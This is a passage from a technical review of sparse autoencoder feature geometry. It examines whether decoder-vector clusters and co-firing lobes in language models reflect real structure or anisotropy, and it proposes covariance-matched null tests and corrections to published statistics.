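Li and colleagues found the lobes by testing whether features that fire in the same documents also have similar decoder vectors. Their SAE was trained on the residual stream at layer 12 and has about 16,000 features, of which about 41 are active on an average token. They counted co-firing in 256-token blocks over 50,000 documents, using up to 1,024 tokens of each document and treating a feature as active when its value exceeded 1.

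Spectral clustering, which looks for groups with strong internal links and weak links to each other, then divided the features into lobes based on their phi coefficients, without using the decoder vectors. With two lobes, the features in one fired mainly on code and mathematics, and those in the other mainly on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for chat and parliamentary dialogue and one for scientific papers.

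"The Geometry of Concepts: Sparse Autoencoder Feature Structure" compares lobes, which are groups of features that tend to fire together, with the features' decoder vectors in two ways. The first test clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors and measured how well the two groupings agreed, using adjusted mutual information, which averages 0 for unrelated groupings and equals 1 for identical ones. The second trained a logistic regression on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder vector, and scored it on the remaining 20%. Agreement was 954 standard deviations above chance in the first test, and prediction accuracy was 74 standard deviations above chance in the second. Of the five measures of co-firing tested, the phi coefficient produced the lobes that best matched the decoder vectors.

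### What the two nulls rule out

The first of these figures comes from shuffling the labels of the cosine clusters. Shuffling keeps each cluster's size, but the members no longer lie near one another, so the shape of the cloud doesn't affect the result. For the second figure, Li and colleagues replaced every decoder vector with a random Gaussian vector rescaled to length 1. These vectors spread equally in all directions, so they don't have the covariance of the real ones either.

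Both nulls show that the link between firing and direction is real, but the number of standard deviations is a poor measure of its strength. Suppose both methods split 16,384 features into equal halves. Shuffling would then give scores with a standard deviation of about 0.00006, so 954 standard deviations would be a score of about 0.06. Two groupings would reach that score by agreeing on 64% of the features, compared with 50% by chance.

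A covariance-matched null would have given almost the same result for this question. Random vectors with the right covariance are still unrelated to when each feature fires, so the groups they form would match the lobes only by chance. Even a very uneven mean or covariance cannot make the two groupings agree beyond chance unless a feature's direction depends on the documents in which it fires.

### One broad direction would be enough

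That dependence could be very simple. Suppose every decoder vector is random except for a small component along one direction, +0.05 for code features and −0.05 for prose features. In 2,304 dimensions, the random part has a standard deviation of about 0.02 along that direction, so the sign of the total component identifies about 99% of the features correctly. Clustering by cosine would find the same split, because the variance along this direction is about seven times that along any other. The added component accounts for only 0.25% of each vector's squared length, and the vectors within each lobe would otherwise be arranged randomly.

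The way an SAE reconstructs activations could create such a direction. The bias can supply the overall mean but not the difference D between the average activation on code and the overall average, so the features active on code have to add up to D. If 41 of them are active at once, each needs to supply only about 1/41 of D, and all code features then have a small component along D. The SAE could instead learn one feature for D that fires on every code token.

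The agreement is good evidence that features for code and features for prose point in different directions on average. It is weaker evidence for many specialised regions like the lobes of a brain. The abstract limits the finding to clusters "at coarse enough scale". One could test this further by removing the code-versus-prose direction from the decoder vectors and checking whether the finer lobes still match.

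### How the mean and covariance reach decoder vectors

A large mean shared by the decoder vectors can be ruled out for most SAEs. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine of random pairs equals the squared length of their mean. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a study of features for informal language, reports average cosines of 0.0007 and 0.0014 among 1,000 randomly chosen features at two layers. The mean decoder vector is therefore only about 0.03 long at one layer and 0.04 at the other, so subtracting it would hardly change any cosine. Features for informal language that respond in several languages were much more similar to one another than the randomly chosen features were.

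Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured the angles between feature vectors and the mean activation in more than 600 SAEs. The median angle was 88 to 93 degrees for encoder vectors and 90 to 94 for decoder vectors, so the features don't cluster around the mean direction as the activations do. Zhang and Wang argue that a feature whose encoder vector lay close to the mean would fire on almost every token, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The angles are weak support for this explanation, because a random direction in 2,304 dimensions is usually within a degree or two of perpendicular to any given vector.

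A mean shared by the rows of GPT-2's input embedding table may explain why some features in its first layer have similar decoder vectors. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the decoder vectors of features that fire on a single word have a mean cosine of 0.103 with each other, compared with 0.022 for the other features in that layer. The single-word features also have a mean cosine of 0.67 with their word's row in the table. If the rest of each vector is unrelated to the others, an average cosine of 0.23 between rows would be enough to produce the observed similarity, since 0.67² × 0.23 is about 0.10. For the other features, whose cosine with the table is 0.39, the same calculation gives 0.035, not far from the measured 0.022. Subtracting the table's mean row from each matching decoder vector, in proportion to the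 overlap, would test whether the shared mean explains the similarity.

Cho and colleagues also estimate a lower intrinsic dimension for the single-word features, 60 compared with 118. Part of this gap may come from sample size, because there are only a few hundred single-word features and neighbour-based estimators give lower values for smaller samples.

Covariance reaches the decoder vectors more easily than the mean does, though not in full. If features fire independently, the covariance of the rebuilt activations is

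C ≈ v₁d₁d₁ᵀ + v₂d₂d₂ᵀ + …

where dᵢ is a decoder vector and vᵢ is the variance of that feature's value. Anyone who clusters decoder vectors gives each of them the same weight and ignores the v's. An SAE can therefore reproduce a direction of enormous variance with one or two features that have large values, and those hardly affect a cloud of 16,000 points.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examines dense features, which fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. The work is mostly on Gemma 2 2B. Many dense features form pairs with nearly opposite decoder vectors, so each pair covers both directions along one line. One such pair reconstructs most of the first principal component of the activations. The other dense features don't lie mainly in the top five principal components. Some track a token's position in its sentence, and others affect how confident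 the model's prediction is.

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features come from the SAE or from the model by removing the subspace that these features span at layer 25 and training a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned very few dense features. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features didn't have this effect. The dense features therefore reflect something in the activations, even when they have no identifiable meaning.

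These pairs are hard for both kinds of clustering. Cosine similarity places the two members at opposite ends of the space, although they describe the same quantity. Counting by blocks fails when features fire often. A feature that fires on a random tenth of tokens will almost certainly fire at least once in a block of 256, so it is present in every block and its phi coefficient with any other feature is undefined.

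### The shape of the whole cloud

Li and colleagues measured the covariance of the decoder vectors and found that its eigenvalues fall off roughly as a power law in their rank. The exponent, fitted to the 100 largest eigenvalues, was −0.24 at layer 0, −0.47 at layer 12 and −0.25 at layer 24. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers compress information into fewer directions.

With a slope of −0.47, the first eigenvalue is about nine times the hundredth, compared with three times for a slope of −0.25. If the power laws held exactly, the participation ratio of those 100 directions would be about 70 at layer 12 and 93 at the outer layers. The cloud is uneven, but far less so than activations in which one direction holds 90% of the variance. The slope was also steeper for decoder vectors than for Gemma's activations, so it does not simply reflect the slope of the activations.

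The null hypothesis here was a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in every direction. Rejecting it shows that the covariance is uneven, but the test would also reject it for a smooth, elongated cloud with no clusters.

Their entropy measure is better suited to finding groups, because it does compare the cloud with a Gaussian of equal covariance. Among all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. Li and colleagues estimate the entropy H of the decoder vectors from nearest-neighbour distances, after reducing them to 100 dimensions, and define

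clustering entropy = H(Gaussian) − H

A value of zero means the cloud is Gaussian. A higher value means it has further structure, which could be clusters or something else, such as a few unusually distant points. Stretching or whitening the data changes both entropies by the same amount, so the difference shouldn't depend on anisotropy.

The printed formula for the Gaussian's entropy contains an error. It reads

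(d/2)(1 + log 2π) + (log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λ_d)

but the sum of logarithms needs a factor of ½, because the λ's are variances. Doubling every vector shows the problem. In 100 dimensions, that adds 100 × log 2, or about 69, to the entropy of any distribution, whereas the printed formula adds 139. The result then depends on the scale of the vectors. The formula for H also seems to lack the logarithm of the volume of a 100-dimensional unit ball, about −91, unless the constant the paper calls Ψ includes it.

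That second omission would shift all layers equally. The missing ½ matters more because it changes the result by half the sum of the log eigenvalues, and the paper reports that this sum peaks in the middle layers. If the code has the same error as the printed formula, the measure includes the differences in covariance that it should have removed.

The paper also gives conflicting descriptions of the middle layers. The text describes the cloud as strongly clustered there, but the figure's caption reports reduced clustering entropy, which would mean weaker clustering by the paper's definition. Both could be right if the figure shows H itself, but then the curve isn't corrected for covariance. Until someone recomputes the measure, it can't show whether clustering is stronger or weaker in the middle layers, where estimates of the activations' intrinsic dimension usually peak.

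### Parallelograms behind distractor directions

Uneven variance seems to have hidden parallelograms among decoder vectors rather than created them. In a parallelogram of countries and capitals, Vienna minus Austria is parallel to Bern minus Switzerland. When Li and colleagues used k-means to cluster such differences between decoder vectors, they found mostly noise.

They found one reason in the activations of single words in early layers. At layer 0, the leading direction among the differences mainly tracked word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words, which distorted the parallelogram. Other distractor directions had no clear interpretation.

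Projecting onto directions found by linear discriminant analysis then made the clusters much tighter and the shapes closer to parallelograms. The method uses word pairs already sorted by relation to find directions in which pairs of the same relation lie close together and different relations lie far apart. The relations were also easier to separate at layer 12 than at layer 0.

But the method chooses the directions using the same relation labels it is meant to recover. Its main step whitens by the variation within each relation, and with fewer word pairs than dimensions, this can separate any labelled groups, even if the labels are random. Shuffling the relation labels would show how much of the improvement comes from this, but Li and colleagues describe no such test. The improved parallelograms are also made of activations, not SAE features, so there is still little evidence for parallelograms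 among SAE features.

### Close neighbours and duplicates

The distance from each decoder vector to its nearest neighbour reveals much smaller clusters. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) asked whether SAEs use many features to represent a single curved feature, such as a circle. If they do, neighbouring decoder vectors along the curve should have cosines close to 1. In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, nearest-neighbour cosines were much higher than for random vectors, but few were close to 1.

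"Random" here means spread equally over all directions. Among 16,000 such vectors in 2,304 dimensions, a vector's cosine with its nearest neighbour is typically about 0.08. If the vectors were confined to 200 dimensions, this cosine would be about 0.27. Covariance could therefore account for part of the excess over the random baseline, but it is very unlikely to produce cosines near 1.

Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 features with a neighbour above 0.97 cosine similarity. Michaud and colleagues checked one of these SAEs and found that all of those neighbours were dead, meaning that they never fired in over 250 million tokens. Many of the live features in these pairs fired on single digits or letters. The tight pairs are artifacts of training, so an analyst who clusters decoder vectors should first remove features that never fire.

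Active features can also be near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 and ranked features by their average share of the total activation on a token. In the median SAE, features in the top quarter took part in 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average active feature. SAEs with 65,000 features, trained on a small model of children's stories, had up to 1.3 million of these pairs. The usual training loss does not penalise inactive duplicates, or two features that write the same direction in different contexts. A tight cluster may therefore reflect how the SAE split one concept into several features rather than how the model relates different concepts.

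How close features are to each other also depends on the SAE. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares features for words that begin with "a" followed by different second letters. Their median cosine similarity was 0.14 in an SAE with 32,768 features and 0.008 in one with 131,072, which also allowed twice as many active features per token. If a cluster appears in only one of two SAEs, it is hard to attribute to the model.

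*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether clusters of decoder vectors occupy fewer dimensions than they have members. The median ratio of members to principal components needed to hold 80% of the variance was 2.18 in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral-7B. Unrelated vectors would also give a ratio above 1. After centring, n perpendicular vectors spread their variance equally over n − 1 directions, so about 0.8(n − 1) components hold 80% of it. This gives a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5 for clusters of more than three. The measured ratios are above this range, clearly so in GPT-2, but by less than a comparison with 1 suggests.

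### Where decoder cosine and co-firing disagree

*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that a high decoder cosine doesn't show whether two features fire on the same tokens or whether one influences the other.

In an example from Zhang and Wang, one Pythia-160M feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but in a sample where the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, they fired together only 7 times. Adding either vector to the activation raised the score of the same target word by a similar amount. It is therefore correct both to group the two features by effect, using decoder cosine, and to separate them by when they fire, using co-firing.

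Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested several measures for grouping features on groups known in advance. In Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19, they took the three features that best represented each of three concepts (colours, days of the week and temperature). A good measure should give high scores within each group and low scores between groups. Decoder cosine did not recover the groups, and neither did ordinary correlation between feature values, even though it measures co-firing. Conditional co-activation, the probability that one feature fires given that another does, and a fitted Ising model gave the clearest groups.

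An Ising model, borrowed from physics, assigns each pattern of active and inactive features the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ)

where sᵢ is +1 if feature i is active and −1 if not. The h's account for how often each feature fires, so J measures the direct link between two features once the model has allowed for all the others. J can be strongly negative within a group. A feature for Monday and one for Thursday almost never fire on the same token, yet both belong to the days of the week, and the strength of their mutual exclusion reveals this.

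Bhalla and colleagues explain why cosine similarity can miss such groups. Three features that together span the space of a curved concept may be perpendicular, and features that each cover one stretch of the curve need not point in similar directions either. Their comparison covers only nine features, which they selected using labelled data. They also warn that raw co-activation does not distinguish features that jointly represent one concept from features for separate concepts that often appear together, and that features active everywhere can dominate it.

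In models of single cells, which take gene activity as input instead of text, the mismatch between which features fire together and which have similar decoder vectors extends across the whole dictionary. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found clear modules of features that fire together. But decoder cosines were only 0.075 standard deviations higher within modules than between them, and a UMAP plot of the decoder vectors showed no structure.

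These results are compatible with the lobes in Gemma. Co-occurrence within a block of 256 tokens mostly reflects the document's topic, so Monday and Thursday features can co-occur in a block even though they don't fire on the same token. The decoder vectors reflect broad topics such as code and prose, but often not whether features belong to the same narrow concept. The cell models show that decoder vectors don't always reflect even broad groupings, though their data may have no division as sharp as the one between code and prose.

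### Correlated features placed close together

If features that co-occur do point in similar directions, it may be because this arrangement is efficient. The usual account of superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, treats any overlap between features as noise. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that overlap helps when the features are correlated.

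They trained a small autoencoder on lists of which of 10,000 words occur in passages of Wikipedia. It compresses each list x into m numbers and rebuilds it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Before the ReLU, the rebuilt value of word i is

|wᵢ|²xᵢ + (sum of wᵢ·wⱼ xⱼ over the other words) + bᵢ

The middle term is the interference. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always occur together and share one direction, each with a squared length of ½. When both are present, each receives ½ from itself and ½ from the other, for the correct total of 1. This uses one dimension and a total squared length of 1, while two perpendicular vectors would need two dimensions and a total squared length of 2. If only one word is present, the other wrongly receives ½, but the ReLU and a negative bias can suppress this error.

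With m = 200, words clustered by meaning in a UMAP plot, with groups such as sports and proper names. With m = 800, the clusters were weaker, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This is consistent with shared directions needing less total weight. Shared directions also helped the autoencoder reconstruct words in context. It reconstructed the names of the Beatles very badly when a name was the only word in the list, but fairly well in real passages, where related words contributed.

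The months formed a circle because January occurs more often with February and December than with August. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* emphasizes the order of the days in a similar result, where weekdays form a circle in language models. High cosines between weekdays could have many causes, but anisotropy is unlikely to put the days in the correct order by accident, because seven points can be arranged on a circle in 360 ways, counting rotations and reflections as the same.

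This account makes it harder to treat covariance as a nuisance. The clusters in the autoencoder exist because of the covariance of the words, so a null that preserves all the covariance may reproduce them, and whitening may erase them. Apollo Research similarly argues that sentences about blue boats lie near other sentences about boats and near other blue things in any space that reflects meaning, because the data are organised that way. Such clusters are real but provide little information about how a model uses its features.

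Prieto and colleagues also found circles that co-occurrence can't explain. A network trained to add numbers modulo a fixed number arranges them in a circle, although no two numbers occur together more often than any others. The network uses the numbers' sines and cosines to calculate the answer. When the researchers removed the directions that carry these values, accuracy fell from 100% to 3%. When they kept only those directions, accuracy was 94%. They have not yet separated the two kinds of structure in a full language model, where a circle of months could come from either co-occurrence or calculation.

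## Tests of clustering against random data with the same covariance

To find out how much of a clustering result anisotropy alone could produce, an analyst can run the same algorithm on random data with the same covariance as the original data. Geneticists have used this comparison for years, but few interpretability researchers have.

### How to build the null

Quigley builds the null in four steps:

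1. Compute the mean μ and the covariance C of the n data points.
2. Find a matrix L for which LLᵀ = C.
3. Draw n vectors ε of independent standard normal numbers and turn each into a null point z = μ + Lε.
4. Compute the statistic of interest on the data and on the null points, then repeat step 3 with fresh draws (ten in most of Quigley's tests) to see how much it varies by chance.

The null points, drawn from a Gaussian, match the data's shared offset, principal axes and variance in every coordinate, apart from sampling error. They do not reproduce separate groups, curved surfaces or coordinates with two-peaked distributions, because a Gaussian cloud is a single ellipsoid, densest at its centre.

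When there are fewer points than coordinates, the covariance matrix C has no variance in some directions, so the null points may span fewer dimensions than the distribution the data came from. Pulling C towards a multiple of the identity matrix avoids this but makes the null too isotropic. Quigley therefore compares the participation ratios of the null and the data, and distrusts the null if they differ by more than three standard deviations.

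An older test called SigClust uses the same idea. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, describe how it splits the data into two clusters with k-means, records the share of variance that remains within them, and does the same for Gaussian points. They also derive what a large Gaussian sample should give. In terms of the variance between the two clusters, their result is

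between-cluster share = (2/π) × λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

If one direction holds 90% of the variance, as it does in the middle layers of some models, then splitting a Gaussian cloud in two accounts for 57% of the variance, even though the cloud contains no groups. That share depends heavily on λ₁, so the analyst needs a good estimate of λ₁. Huang and colleagues found that the original version of SigClust gave far too many false positives when the data had few points, many coordinates and one huge eigenvalue, as a small sample from a strongly anisotropic layer does.

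### What other nulls keep

| Null | Construction | Keeps | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Draw every coordinate from the same normal distribution | Numbers of points and coordinates | Mean, covariance, groups |
| Coordinate-shuffled | Shuffle each coordinate's values among the points, one coordinate at a time | The distribution of each coordinate | Correlations, and groups that depend on them |
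| Covariance-matched | Draw Gaussian points with the data's mean and covariance | Mean, covariance | Groups, curvature, multiple peaks |
| Retrained on shuffled text | Shuffle the words of the training text and train a new model | Word frequencies, training settings | Which words occur together |

The isotropic null is the easiest to reject because any unevenness in the data is enough. Li and colleagues used isotropic random decoder vectors as their null.

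The coordinate-shuffled null helps identify clusters caused by rogue dimensions. In the earlier example, a coordinate that switches between +60 and −60 creates two groups. Shuffling its values among the points keeps both spikes in its distribution, so k-means finds two groups again. The covariance-matched null replaces the spikes with one bell curve of the same variance, so the groups disappear. If clustering in the real data is stronger than in the covariance-matched null but no stronger than in the coordinate-shuffled null, it probably comes from the values of single coordinates.

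### Category clusters in 14 language models

Abrahao applied the covariance-matched null to GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each token that appeared at least 50 times in a sample of Wikipedia, Abrahao averaged the second-to-last layer's activations over the positions just before it. This gave 500 to 560 points per model, or about 25,000 with a larger sample. Abrahao then used k-means to group these averages into ten clusters, which partly matched parts of speech.

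The score is the spread within categories divided by the squared distance between their centres, so a lower score means tighter clusters. Abrahao and others compared such scores with those of randomly shuffled categories and cited improvements of several hundred times as evidence of learned structure. On the larger sample, the real categories scored 703 to 865 times lower than shuffled ones. But k-means clusters of covariance-matched Gaussian points, a null with no linguistic structure, also scored 458 to 769 times lower than shuffled categories. On the smaller sample, the factors were 20 to 31 for the models and 12 to 25 for the null. The models' factors were only 1.1 to 1.75 times those of their nulls.

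The original factors are large because shuffled categories score worse as the sample grows. Their centres all lie near the overall mean, and the squared distances between those centres shrink in inverse proportion to the number of points. The real categories therefore look better by comparison, even though they have not changed. The larger sample has nearly 50 times as many points as the smaller one, and its factors are about 30 times as large.

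Abrahao prefers a measure that doesn't depend on shuffling, which splits the total variance of the activations into three parts:

total = variance within each next token + variance among the tokens of a category + variance between categories

Variation among contexts that lead to the same next token accounts for 79 to 91% of the variance in every model except GPT-2 XL. Differences between tokens in the same category account for 4 to 13%, and differences between the ten categories account for 4 to 12%. In GPT-2 XL, the categories account for 28%, but their centres lie almost on a line, so most of this is variation in a single direction. K-means chooses categories that make their share of the variance large, so 4 to 12% is a high estimate. Untrained models have about a tenth as much category structure, so training produces some of it.

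### What two real clusters do to their own null

Abrahao describes the factor of 1.1 to 1.75 as a lower bound, because real categories contribute to the covariance that the random data is built to match. This effect can be large, as it is for the two round groups used earlier (standard deviation 1 in each of 25 directions, centres 6 apart) if both are equally common.

After centring, the group centres lie at +3 and −3 on one axis. The variance is 1 + 3² = 10 along that axis and 1 along each of the other 24, for a total of 34. The participation ratio is 9.3. Either group alone has a participation ratio of 25, so all of the anisotropy comes from the distance between the groups.

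K-means finds the true groups, and the variance between them is 9/34, or 26%, of the total. The matched Gaussian has the same long axis, so by the formula above, splitting it in two accounts for (2/π) × 10/34, or 19%, of its variance. The share for the real clusters is only 1.4 times the share for the Gaussian. Dividing the variance between clusters by the variance within them, which is closer to Abrahao's score, gives a ratio of 1.56 instead.

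Moving the groups further apart hardly helps on the first measure. With centres at +a and −a, the two shares have the ratio

(π/2) × a² / (1 + a²)

This ratio never exceeds 1.57, because moving the clusters apart also spreads out the random data, which has the same covariance. A ratio of 1.5 can therefore come from two almost perfectly separate clusters.

Data with more clusters can exceed the null by a larger factor. If the data formed ten tight groups of equal size, all equally far apart, nearly all the variance would lie between groups. K-means could capture only about a third of the variance in a Gaussian with the same covariance, so the real share would be roughly three times the null's. Abrahao's score would exceed its null value by an even larger factor. Abrahao's results therefore count against ten tight, evenly spaced categories, but they are compatible with a few distinct groups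 inside a broad cloud or with many overlapping groups.

### Word embeddings that differ from their null

Rejecting the null shows only that the data contain something besides their mean and covariance, which may not be clusters. SigClust defines a cluster as a sample from one Gaussian, and Huang and colleagues point out that points spread uniformly over a region might not count as a single cluster under that definition.

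For example, Quigley took the 300-coordinate GloVe and Word2Vec vectors of 2,000 words from across the frequency range, scaled them to length 1 and estimated their intrinsic dimension from 20 neighbours. The estimates were 26 for GloVe and 27 for Word2Vec, compared with 61 and 71 for random Gaussian data with the same covariance. The random data vary in all 300 dimensions, so the method greatly underestimates their dimension, and its estimates for the words mean little without this comparison. But the comparison does show that the word vectors have a lower local dimension than Gaussian data with the same covariance.

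Quigley tested whether this thinness comes from language by training new models on 500 million words of Wikipedia and on three shuffled copies of that text. Skip-gram, in the table, is one of Word2Vec's training methods.

| | Real text | Null for real text | Shuffled text | Null for shuffled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 27.2 | 61.0 | 71.1 | 75.6 |
| GloVe | 32.1 | 53.7 | 42.2 | 38.2 |

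Shuffling the text reduces the gap between the dimension estimate and its null from 33.8 to 4.6 with skip-gram, and changes the sign of the gap with GloVe. The low dimension therefore depends mostly on which words occur together.

Quigley found that tight clusters of words had little effect on the estimated dimension of GloVe and Word2Vec embeddings, which changed by at most 0.6 when the clustered words were removed. The clusters came from running HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and leaves the rest unassigned, on 20,000 words. It assigned only about 5% of the words to clusters, forming three in GloVe and seven in Word2Vec. Many of these clusters reflected document formats, such as news boilerplate, surnames or the cities named at the top of news reports, and none corresponded to colours, animals or emotions. The number of clusters also depended on the minimum cluster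 size. In Word2Vec, it fell from 205 to none as the minimum rose from 5 to 200 words.

A second statistic passed the covariance test but gave an unclear result after retraining. Neighbouring words share more of their own neighbours than expected under the null. The average curvature score, which measures this overlap, was 0.167 in GloVe and 0.075 in its null. But skip-gram models trained on shuffled text reproduced 91% of the corresponding excess. Their overlap came from hubs, the largest with about 900 links, compared with 74 in the model trained on real text, so similar scores can come from very different arrangements. A third statistic, which some researchers read as a sign of tree-like hierarchy, was within two standard deviations of its null in both released embeddings.

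Quigley warns against relying on the usual threshold of three standard deviations, because two random samples of words from the same embedding differed by about that much. Quigley therefore treats results below about seven standard deviations as provisional. The gaps in dimension are over 100 standard deviations.

### Nulls that match other properties

Some comparisons need random data that matches a property other than covariance. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) found the six directions of change in each model's final activation that most affect its next-token probabilities, and recorded how much each direction changes the probability of every word. The resulting six-dimensional spaces had an overlap of 0.698 between models from different families. Shuffling the words reduced the overlap to 0.025, so the agreement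 looks very strong against this baseline.

But some words move much more than others, and they tend to be the same words in every model because the models predict similar things. If only the same six words moved in every model, the spaces would coincide whatever the directions of movement. Picozzi therefore built a null that keeps the size of each word's movement and randomises only its direction. The null's overlap was 0.636. The original overlap exceeds this by 0.063 before rounding, or about 9% of the original figure, with a 95% interval of 0.056 to 0.070.

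Abrahao used a similar control for word frequency. In all 14 models, pairs of common categories had more opposed centres than pairs of rare ones. The cosines showed the same pattern after Abrahao shuffled the category labels only among words of similar frequency, so Abrahao dropped the claim.

In another of Picozzi's comparisons, anisotropy hid agreement between models. Picozzi measured the cosines between unembedding rows for words that are single tokens in every model, and compared the patterns of cosines across model families. The raw agreement was 0.498, and one model's pattern was negatively correlated with all the others. Subtracting each model's vocabulary mean raised the agreement to 0.885. The overlap excess stayed at 0.063, because it depends on the models' predictions, which don't change when the same vector is subtracted from every unembedding row.

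### Whether clusters cause the anisotropy

In the two-group example, the dominant direction exists only because there are two groups. An analyst who removed it as a nuisance would also remove the clusters, and could then wrongly conclude that anisotropy had created them. A matched null can't show whether the clusters caused the anisotropy or the reverse, because it takes the covariance as given.

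The shape of the data along the dominant direction is more informative. The two groups form separate humps at +3 and −3, while the null forms a single bell curve. Excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian, is −1.6 for the two groups and about +120 for a coordinate that equals 3,000 on one token in 128 and is close to zero elsewhere. We can therefore use it to distinguish two balanced groups from a massive activation, although both can produce one huge eigenvalue.

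Another test uses labels that don't come from the activations, such as parts of speech. Subtracting each group's mean from its members removes the variance due to differences between the group means. In the example, the largest eigenvalue falls from 10 to 1. If a direction is still dominant afterward, differences between those group means don't explain its dominance.

In Abrahao's results for models other than GPT-2 XL, differences between next tokens, both within and between categories, hold only 9 to 21% of the variance. Groups of next tokens therefore can't create a direction that holds most of the variance in that layer. Groups based on something else, such as document topic, still could, because their effect is part of the variation within each next token.

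Quigley's retrained models provide experimental evidence, though only for word embeddings, and the results differ between skip-gram and GloVe. Skip-gram has a participation ratio of 127 out of 300 when trained on real text and 256 when trained on shuffled text, so the relations between words create most of its anisotropy. GloVe's ratio instead falls from 96 on real text to 11 on shuffled text. Quigley ran HDBSCAN on only one shuffled model of each kind and found no clusters in either. Word frequency alone can evidently produce extreme anisotropy without clusters.

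The order of events during training could help show whether categories cause the anisotropy in language models. In Pythia, the share of variance between categories rises sharply between training steps 32 and 64, peaks at 15 to 21% within the first thousand steps and falls to about 5 to 7% by mid-training. If categories do cause the anisotropy, the leading eigenvalues should rise and fall with this share. Abrahao leaves this kind of comparison to later work.

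### A test for SAE decoder vectors

No published study appears to have clustered SAE decoder vectors and then repeated the clustering on random data with the same covariance. The entropy measure of Li and colleagues comes closest, but its printed formula doesn't correctly remove the covariance.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) used random groups of decoder vectors as a null. It sorted 16,384 decoder vectors from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B into 512 or 768 groups, each close to a low-dimensional subspace, and looked for groups whose features together trace out a simplex. Thirteen groups passed the screening, compared with three of the random groups of the same sizes. But an algorithm that searches for vectors near a common subspace should find groups that do better than random ones even in an elongated Gaussian cloud.

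Levinson then checked whether a token's position in the simplex predicts the next token better than the group's best single feature does. Five of the 13 real groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of the three random groups did. This is weak evidence because there were so few random groups. If the five passes had been spread by chance among all 16 groups, all three random groups would still have failed 29% of the time. The random groups also had 17 to 51 features, compared with 4 to 26 for the real ones, and a larger group has more chances to contain one very good feature, which would make the test harder to pass.

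Other studies of decoder vectors, including *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, do not compare their results with any matched random data. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which trained SAEs on embeddings of whole texts, reordered the decoder matrix to look for blocks of similar features and found no meaningful clustering.

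A proper test should exclude both features that never fire and features that reconstruct a massive activation, because the latter can form a cluster of their own. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found 38 to 106 of these reconstructing features in each SAE they trained. The features together reconstruct the first principal component, so their decoder vectors all lie partly along it, and almost none of them recur when training starts from a different random seed.

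The analyst would then draw Gaussian vectors with the mean and covariance of the remaining decoder vectors, rescale them to length 1, check the participation ratio, and cluster both sets with the same settings. With 16,000 features in 2,304 dimensions, the analyst has enough points to estimate the covariance directly. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) extends SigClust to every split in a tree of clusters. The analyst could use this method to test the division between code and prose first, then any division within prose.

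A second null could test whether one broad direction explains the lobes. The analyst would rotate the decoder vectors onto their principal axes and shuffle the values on each axis separately. This preserves the covariance and any double peak along an axis, such as one that separates code from prose. If the lobes are more distinct than those in the Gaussian data but not those in the shuffled data, they would come from broad directions of that kind. If they are more distinct than those in both, that would be evidence of finer groups.

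Neither null shows how the decoder vectors got their covariance. To investigate this, the analyst could train a new SAE on Gaussian activations with the same mean and covariance as the model's own, then cluster its decoder vectors. Any clusters would come from the covariance of the activations and the way SAEs learn, since Gaussian activations contain no concepts. Clusters that appeared across several random seeds, but only in SAEs trained on real activations, would depend on something in the activations besides their mean and covariance.

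## Published comparisons repeated with and without a correction

Computing the same quantity with and without a correction shows whether the conclusion changes, and it is a quicker check than a matched null. Some studies report both values, and the correction doesn't always lower the similarity.

### Negation directions in Gemma 3

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, asked whether models represent negation the same way across languages. For English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, they took 150 pairs of sentences that differ only in negation. They subtracted the average activation of the positive sentences from that of the negative ones, then compared the four directions. The table shows the average cosine between these directions before and after they set the largest coordinate to zero.

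| Model | Largest coordinate's share of squared length | Cosine, all coordinates | Cosine without the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.2–52.7% | 0.540 | 0.642 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 85.5–92.6% | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.9–93.2% | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.1–3.8% | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0–1.3% | 0.667 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1–1.9% | 0.658 | 0.657 |

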